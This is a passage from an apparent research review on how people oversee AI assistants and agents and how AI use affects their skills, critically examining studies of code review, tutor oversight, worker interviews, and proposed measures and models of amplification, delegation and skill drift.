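Reviewing was harder. Developers found the agent's code difficult to understand because they hadn't written it, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each time the agent fixed a problem, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. Some therefore took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests. The planted defects in the laboratory study show that code can pass its tests and still be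 wrong.

How carefully they reviewed depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, and all of them described their own habits, so they may have overstated how thoroughly they reviewed.

### Oversight as a weekly job

Even a careful overseer may lose interest over a few months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course in Germany for a 12-week term. An AI assistant discussed exercises with 159 students, and each tutor had to read at least five of the anonymous conversations a week and comment on the AI's behavior. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

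After six weeks, the tutors called the work repetitive and doubted that it had any effect. Their comments were not yet influencing the AI, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the comments first. In week 9, the researchers changed the system in six ways.

| Change | What the tutors reported or did |
|---|---|
| Filter conversations, for example by length | Liked being able to choose interesting ones, though the work was still repetitive |
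| Share a conversation with other tutors | Valued the "sense of community" |
| Receive comments on their own feedback | Found this useful but wanted it sooner and more often |
| Save a conversation for later | Discussed it little, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Send a message to a student | Used it to intervene more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| See the AI's instructions revised once, based on their feedback | Saw more purpose in the work but wanted continuing improvements |

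In the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the eighth reported no change. But seven felt only as connected to other people as before, or less so, although they praised sharing conversations. The researchers suggest that the new feature made tutors notice what the job had been lacking.

The tutors also disagreed about how the AI should behave. One realised they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better screen can't solve this, because somebody has to define good behaviour before an overseer can recognise a departure from it.

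Every tutor received all six changes at once, so the study can't separate their effects from one another or from the effect of the approaching end of term. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the AI's errors they caught. But it shows that people can judge an AI's output for themselves and still have almost no influence on it. By the time a tutor read a conversation, the student had already received the AI's advice.

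### What workers say about their skills

Oviedo-Trespalacios, Laksanadjaja and Torkamaan (2026), in *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, interviewed 38 professionals in the Netherlands who could use generative AI at work. Participants included consultants, academics, engineers and civil servants, and 63% had no more than five years' experience.

Some said they had learned from the AI's writing or used the time it saved for more instructive work. About 70% described uses of AI that had not noticeably changed their skills, yet about 80% expected that AI could harm professional skills over time. Few thought they had become too dependent on it themselves, and educators tended to worry about their students instead.

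Both views could be right, since a loss might take years to appear. People may also fail to notice a loss, like the Turkish students who thought practising with an open chatbot had done them no harm. The interviews didn't test anyone's skills, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Some of what the researchers class as "maintenance" looks more like missed learning. One participant who had used AI to write in an unfamiliar style said their skills had not declined, but added, "I also didn't learn anything new". Another now received only two comments on a draft because the AI had already improved it, and so learned less from colleagues. For people early in their careers, missed learning may matter more than losing existing skills, and a survey that asked only whether skills had declined would not detect it.

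About half of the participants had also changed their minds about which skills were worth keeping. One compared losing some of them to letting one's handwriting deteriorate. Letting a skill decline is reasonable if the AI will always be available and the person never has to check work that depends on that skill. Someone who remains responsible for catching the AI's mistakes may still need the skill, even if they no longer use it to produce anything.

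### How active oversight turns passive

Several of these accounts describe people who check the AI's work at first and gradually stop. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The testers who approved a growing share of Anthropic's permission prompts seem to have changed in a similar way during a single session, although their formal role stayed the same.

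A visible failure may reverse the change for a while. In each round of the programming experiment, one task contained an error that the automatic checks flagged. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only one of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people alert, but that this may fade after a single success.

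The figures don't fit that explanation very well. Participants fixed about 39% of the hidden defects that came before the flagged error in the same round. If their alertness had simply worn off, they should have returned to about that rate instead of falling to 9%. Only six people contributed to the lower figure, so chance probably exaggerated the drop. A larger study could vary the number of successes between a failure and the next hidden defect to see how quickly people stop checking.

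Researchers also need detailed records like these when an experiment assigns people a role, to see whether they keep to it. Someone told to review every output may review the first ten and then start accepting the rest without checking them, and an average over the whole session would hide the change.

Observing people can't establish how their way of working affects their skill. The consulting experiment came close, but it would have needed a second unaided task some weeks later to show whether the centaurs had really improved more than the self-automators who began at the same level.

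## Frameworks that separate assistance from delegation, and how far they have been tested

The labels for the consultants (cyborg, centaur and self-automator) came from observing how people used an AI. Other researchers have started by defining the difference between AI that supports a person's thinking and AI that replaces it. For example, *Human-AI Collaboration: From Paradoxes to Patterns* (Weiss, 2026) lists four patterns of collaboration: assistance, delegation, instruction and co-creation. Such a distinction helps a teacher or an employer only if someone can measure which pattern a person is following.

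*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes formulas to distinguish amplification from delegation. In "amplification", a person and an AI together do better than either could alone, and the person's own ability stays intact. In "delegation", reasoning gradually passes to the AI, and the person gets worse at working without it. Because harm is part of this definition, no study that uses it could find delegation harmless. For example, a programmer who handed over Python syntax to an AI for a year and lost no ability would not count as delegating.

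### Four measures

Write H for the person's score alone, A for the AI's score alone and J for their joint score. The four measures are:

amplification index = (J − the better of H and A) / the better of H and A

dependency ratio D = A / J

human reliance index = 1 − D

drift rate = (later H − earlier H) / time between the two tests

A high human reliance index is supposed to mean that the person contributed a lot, even though the name suggests that they relied heavily on the AI.

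Di Santi and Florida give the example of an engineer who finds the cause of a fault 70% of the time. An AI finds it 80% of the time, and the two together find it 92% of the time. The amplification index is (0.92 − 0.80)/0.80 = 0.15, the dependency ratio is 0.80/0.92 = 0.87, and the human reliance index is 0.13. By their rough guide, a dependency ratio between 0.5 and 0.8 means balanced collaboration, and one between 0.8 and 1 means that the AI dominates. The engineer may therefore be moving toward delegation, even though the pair does better than either alone. Finding out would require testing her again without the AI. If she then found the cause 66% of the time after four months, her drift rate would be −0.01 a month.

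The example is optimistic. If the engineer's errors and the AI's are unrelated, both diagnose about 56% of the faults correctly, and only one of them does for another 38%. To reach 92%, she would have to choose the right diagnosis in about 95% of the cases where only one of them had it. Most people fall well short of this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that AI improved people's performance, but that a person and an AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same in an older and almost entirely different set of studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs came closer to outperforming their better member when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031), although those studies may also have differed in other ways.

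The drift rate is the most useful of the four measures because it requires repeated tests without the AI. Clinics already collect such data. The Polish doctors' detection rate without AI fell by about 2 percentage points a month, though a change in their patients could explain the drop. Di Santi and Florida treat a drift of zero or more as sustainable, but that standard is too low for beginners, who may improve with an AI and still learn less than they would have without it.

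### Two axes that carry one number

Di Santi and Florida plot the amplification index against the dependency ratio. Where both are high, the pair performs very well, but the AI dominates and the person's skill declines. They call this region the "automation trap".

That corner is almost empty. Whenever the AI alone is at least as good as the person alone, the better solo score is A, so

amplification index = (J − A)/A = J/A − 1 = 1/D − 1

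In the engineer's case, 1/0.87 − 1 again gives 0.15. Either number can be calculated from the other, and the human reliance index adds no further information. If the person is better than the AI, the gain is lower than 1/D − 1 because it is measured from a higher starting point, so no pair of values can lie above that curve. The largest possible gain is 25% with a dependency ratio of 0.8, 11% with 0.9, and zero with 1.

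The dependency ratio is also a poor measure of dependence. For example, Ana, Ben and Carla judged hotel reviews with an AI that got 70 out of 100 right. Ana could usually tell good advice from bad and ended with 86 right, but her ratio of 0.81 puts her in the band where the AI dominates. Ben and Carla both ended with 70 right, so they have the same ratio of 1, although Carla followed the AI twice as often when they disagreed. Someone who got 70 right without looking at the AI's answers would also have a ratio of 1. To measure dependence, researchers would need to record what people did with the advice, as Guo and colleagues did.

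Di Santi and Florida suggest that researchers could use error rates or completion times as scores, but their formulas work only if a higher score is better. With the engineer's error rates (0.30, 0.20 and 0.08), the amplification index shows a 73% loss, even though her performance improved greatly.

### A simulation in place of people

The only test found of these measures is Di Santi and Florida's own computer simulation. They chose a simulation partly to avoid exposing people to conditions that might weaken their skills. In it, 1,000 agents, each with six skills rated from 0 to 1, work through a stream of random tasks. The agents first work alone and then get an AI, and later the tasks become harder and less familiar. The researchers periodically switch the AI off and measure how well the agents do without it.

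An agent that works alone improves each skill the task calls for:

new skill = old skill + 0.05 × (1 − old skill) × level the task requires

With the AI, 0.05 becomes 0.00105, and using the AI can also reduce skills. An agent with a skill of 0.5 that meets a task requiring 0.8 therefore gains 0.02 alone and about 0.0004 with the AI. The researchers thus assumed that people learn about 48 times faster without AI. They don't claim that this matches human learning, and the assumption rules out results like those at Middlebury College, where students with access to AI learned slightly more.

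The table shows the setting that Di Santi and Florida considered most favourable to amplification. They ran each condition 20 times with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance events in a simulation.

| Use of the AI | Amplification index | Dependency ratio | Drift rate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1.00 | −0.0004 (0.0039) |
| Mixed | −0.028 | 1.03 | 0.0001 (0.0037) |
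| Minimal | −0.265 | 1.48 | 0.0001 (0.0038) |

The agents that used the AI least have the highest dependency ratio. Di Santi and Florida explain that a ratio above 1 means the pair did worse than the AI alone, which is true, but the name suggests a measure of reliance on the AI. The figures for these agents also don't fit the formulas, since a ratio of 1.48 implies an index of −0.325 or lower, not −0.265, unless the scores varied widely within each run.

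The drift rate, which is meant to detect skill loss, barely differed between agents that always used the AI and those that sometimes used it. The difference was 0.0005, about an eighth of the variation between runs. With 20 runs of each kind, a difference that small could easily be chance, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 900 of each.

The timing of measurement may explain this. Di Santi and Florida averaged the measures over a final stretch of each run, when most of the loss may already have happened. In a separate set of runs with mixed use, they varied how fast skills declined. The agents retained between 33% and 100% of their skill, yet the drift rate stayed between 0.0000 and 0.0001, because an agent that has lost two-thirds of its skill and then levelled off has the same drift rate as one that has lost nothing. A company could make the same mistake if it began testing its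 staff five years after introducing an AI, without scores from before the AI arrived.

### Where the amplification came from

In the original simulation, no agent working with the AI did better than the better of the two working alone. Even when Di Santi and Florida removed skill loss entirely, the index for mixed use rose only from −0.028 to −0.021. They conclude that preserving people's skills is not enough for amplification.

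The simulation could hardly have shown amplification. In every one of those runs, the joint score is exactly 1 higher than the amplification index, so the better solo score must have been 1, the top of the scale, which left no room for improvement. Di Santi and Florida then tried 2,640 combinations of settings, including less reliable AIs, and again found no amplification. But in this model, an agent that uses the AI simply receives the AI's score. It cannot judge which answers to accept, which is how Ana beat both her solo score and the AI's.

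The researchers therefore added a "synergy" term:

score with the AI = A + α × H × A

α sets how much the person's own ability adds to the AI's work. The engineer's 92% corresponds to an α of about 0.21. With this term, the index was positive in 556 of 1,215 runs (46%), mostly when α was about 0.25 or higher. It was never positive with the most reliable AI. Di Santi and Florida attribute this to the higher score that the pair had to beat. The term adds a bonus for any agent that keeps some skill, so the runs show only how the formula behaves when α is large enough, not whether any real way of working with an AI has an α above zero.

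Di Santi and Florida expected hidden losses to appear when agents faced unfamiliar tasks. Their simulation included tests of this, but the published results omit the scores.

In their defence, Di Santi and Florida say that studies of people are "logically subsequent" to defining the measures. That is fair for estimating a rate of skill loss, which requires a measure first, but researchers can already try the formulas on existing experiments. In the Turkish mathematics trial, students scored 28 in practice on their own and 42 with the open chatbot, which was right about 51% of the time. The amplification index is therefore about −0.18. Students scored 65 with the guided tutor, which had the teachers' correct solutions and so would have scored close to 100 itself, giving an index of about −0.35. (These figures are rough because the students' marks and the chatbot's accuracy are not quite the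 same measure.) The index ranks the tutor below the chatbot, even though only the chatbot detectably harmed exam scores, because a tutor is supposed to hold back answers and doing so lowers the index.

### A model of the next few decades

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, ask what AI might do to people's general abilities over a lifetime. Their model has three variables. X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. Y is crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has learned. Z is the capability of AI. Without AI, the two human abilities change each year as follows:

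change in X = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

change in Y = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

Reasoning ability and knowledge each help the other grow, and the terms with minus signs stop either from growing without limit. The two abilities settle at about 88 and 105 on an IQ-like scale where 100 is the young-adult average. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the numbers to resemble ordinary ageing between 20 and 60.

AI then changes the four numbers that multiply X and Y:

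new number = old number + ω × R⁴/(R⁴ + 1)

R is AI's capability relative to the person's, and ω sets the direction and maximum size of AI's effect on that number. Jolakoski and colleagues used published test scores to estimate R at 0.54 for a frontier model, which gives 8% of the maximum effect. The estimate depends heavily on the tests of long-term memory, on which the AI did badly. Without them, R rises to 0.72 and the effect to 21% of the maximum. In the model, AI also has a ceiling that rises with X and Y, which is why the researchers call the process coevolution.

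Whether people gain or lose depends on the values of ω, which Jolakoski and colleagues varied rather than estimated from data. In one case, AI weakens fluid reasoning but helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, both abilities end up lower. If it is more than 1.89 times as large, both end up higher, because the extra knowledge supports reasoning. Between those thresholds, people know more but reason less well, so a study that tested only knowledge would miss the loss.

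The model also has a tipping point. If AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge enough, people's abilities no longer settle at a stable level once AI capability passes a certain point. As AI approached that point, people would take longer and longer to recover from a setback. Researchers could look for this by testing people repeatedly after a setback such as a long illness or a career break. Jolakoski and colleagues call it a theoretical prediction because the model leaves out differences between people and random fluctuations.

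In another version, abilities rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle, with fluid intelligence ranging from about 9 to 43. Even 43 is almost four standard deviations below average, so this is hard to take as a forecast for a population.

Jolakoski and colleagues suggest estimating ω from long-term data on students or professionals who use AI. Such a study would have to be very large or very long. If AI's maximum effect were to increase the drag on reasoning by half and strengthen the link to knowledge by a quarter, reasoning would eventually fall by almost 6 points and knowledge by about 4. But the equations imply that reasoning would fall by less than one point in the first year. To detect this first-year fall with a single test, researchers would need more than 5,000 people who use AI, and as many who don't to separate the effects of AI from those of ageing.

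Cash and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether AI affects general abilities at all. The experiments with fractions and programming tested particular skills, so they can't supply values for ω.

### The ACTIVE framework and its data

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, offer advice instead of equations. ACTIVE has six parts:

- **A**wareness of what one can do oneself and what the AI can do
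- **C**ritical verification of the AI's output, for example against independent sources
- **T**ransparent records of where a person reviewed, changed or overrode it
- **I**terative skill development, including protected time for work without AI
- **V**erification confidence calibration, which means comparing one's confidence with actual results
- **E**thical evaluation, including long-term effects on expertise.

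The advice draws on three surveys of students and staff at a German institute over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Each survey included the same four mathematics problems, ranging from "What is 20% of 150?" to finding the most profitable production plan under several constraints. Respondents could use ChatGPT.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
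| Said they could solve difficult problems on their own | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Said they could check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Asked ChatGPT about the hardest of the four problems | 41% | 44% | 64% |
| Thought the answer to it was correct | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Got it right | 50% | 47% | 48% |

On the face of it, people came to rely on AI more, doubted their own ability more and trusted its answers more, while their results stayed the same. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the hard part of working with AI has shifted from finding solutions to checking them.

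The data are too limited to show a trend. Confidence in solving problems alone fell from 90% to 73%, but each of the two surveys had only about 20 answers, so the fall could be chance. Respondents also joined and left between surveys, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%, which could by itself have lowered the group's confidence. The surveys can't show whether anyone lost skill, because there was no comparison group without AI and nobody took a test with the AI removed.

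Overconfidence on the hardest problem is better supported, though its size is uncertain. Hümmer and colleagues report a gap of 46 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in the third survey. The percentages imply that 15 of 16 people thought the answer was correct, whereas the accuracy figure covers 23 people. Even if all 11 correct answers came from those 16, only 69% of them were right, which still leaves a gap of 25 points. (One table in the paper puts accuracy at 13%, but the counts elsewhere support 48%.)

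None of this tests the advice itself, and Hümmer and colleagues say that ACTIVE is "not yet empirically validated". Other studies bear on some of its parts. Regular days without AI did not obviously protect the Polish doctors, while feedback on how people used an assistant may have helped them with fractions later. Researchers would have to settle what ACTIVE consists of before they could test it as a whole, because Hümmer and colleagues list only five parts when they discuss its limitations, and several of the letters stand for different things there than they do elsewhere in the paper.

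### Tests by other researchers

Cognitive surrender and the cyborg typology are both based on observations of people, and other teams have begun to work with them. Using different questions and a different model, Marcoccia and colleagues confirmed that people readily adopt an AI's wrong answers, but they did not test whether surrender differs from offloading. They also leave open whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right, and whether teaching people how AI fails would help.

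*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) sorted forecasters into groups similar to those used for the consultants: cyborgs, automators and "validators", who used the AI to reinforce what they already thought. It scored them by the average squared difference between their stated probabilities and the outcomes, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The nine cyborgs scored 3.8, compared with 5.5 for AI models working alone and 10.4 for the 24 automators.

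So amplification seems possible for a few people, although the cyborgs' advantage over the AI models as a group could be chance (p = 0.06). The automators' result is odd, since people who passed on an AI's forecasts should have done about as well as the AI. The cyborgs' way of working may also not explain their success, because they scored higher on intellectual humility than the other forecasters who used AI and seem to have adopted it on their own rather than been assigned to it. Among the consultants, the centaurs were the most accurate, but the forecasting study has no matching group, so it can't test that ranking.

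The table shows how far researchers have tested each framework on people.

| Framework | Can an observer tell which category a person is in? | Random assignment to ways of working | Test without the AI afterwards | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification and delegation (Di Santi and Florida) | Partly: the scores are measurable, but the dependency ratio does not reflect how people use the AI | Simulated agents only | Simulated agents only | None found |
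| Coevolution model (Jolakoski and colleagues) | Partly: ability tests exist, but nobody has measured AI's effects on the links between abilities | No | No | No test on people to repeat |
| ACTIVE (Hümmer and colleagues) | No: it is a set of recommendations | No | No | No test of the advice to repeat |
| Cognitive surrender (Shaw and Nave) | Partly: only when the AI is wrong, and from the answer rather than the thinking behind it | Of the AI's accuracy, time limits and rewards, but not of surrender or offloading | No test of lasting effects | Of following wrong advice, but not of the difference from offloading |
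| Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators (Randazzo and colleagues) | Yes, from records of the conversation | No | None reported | Similar groups in one forecasting study, but no repeat of the original |
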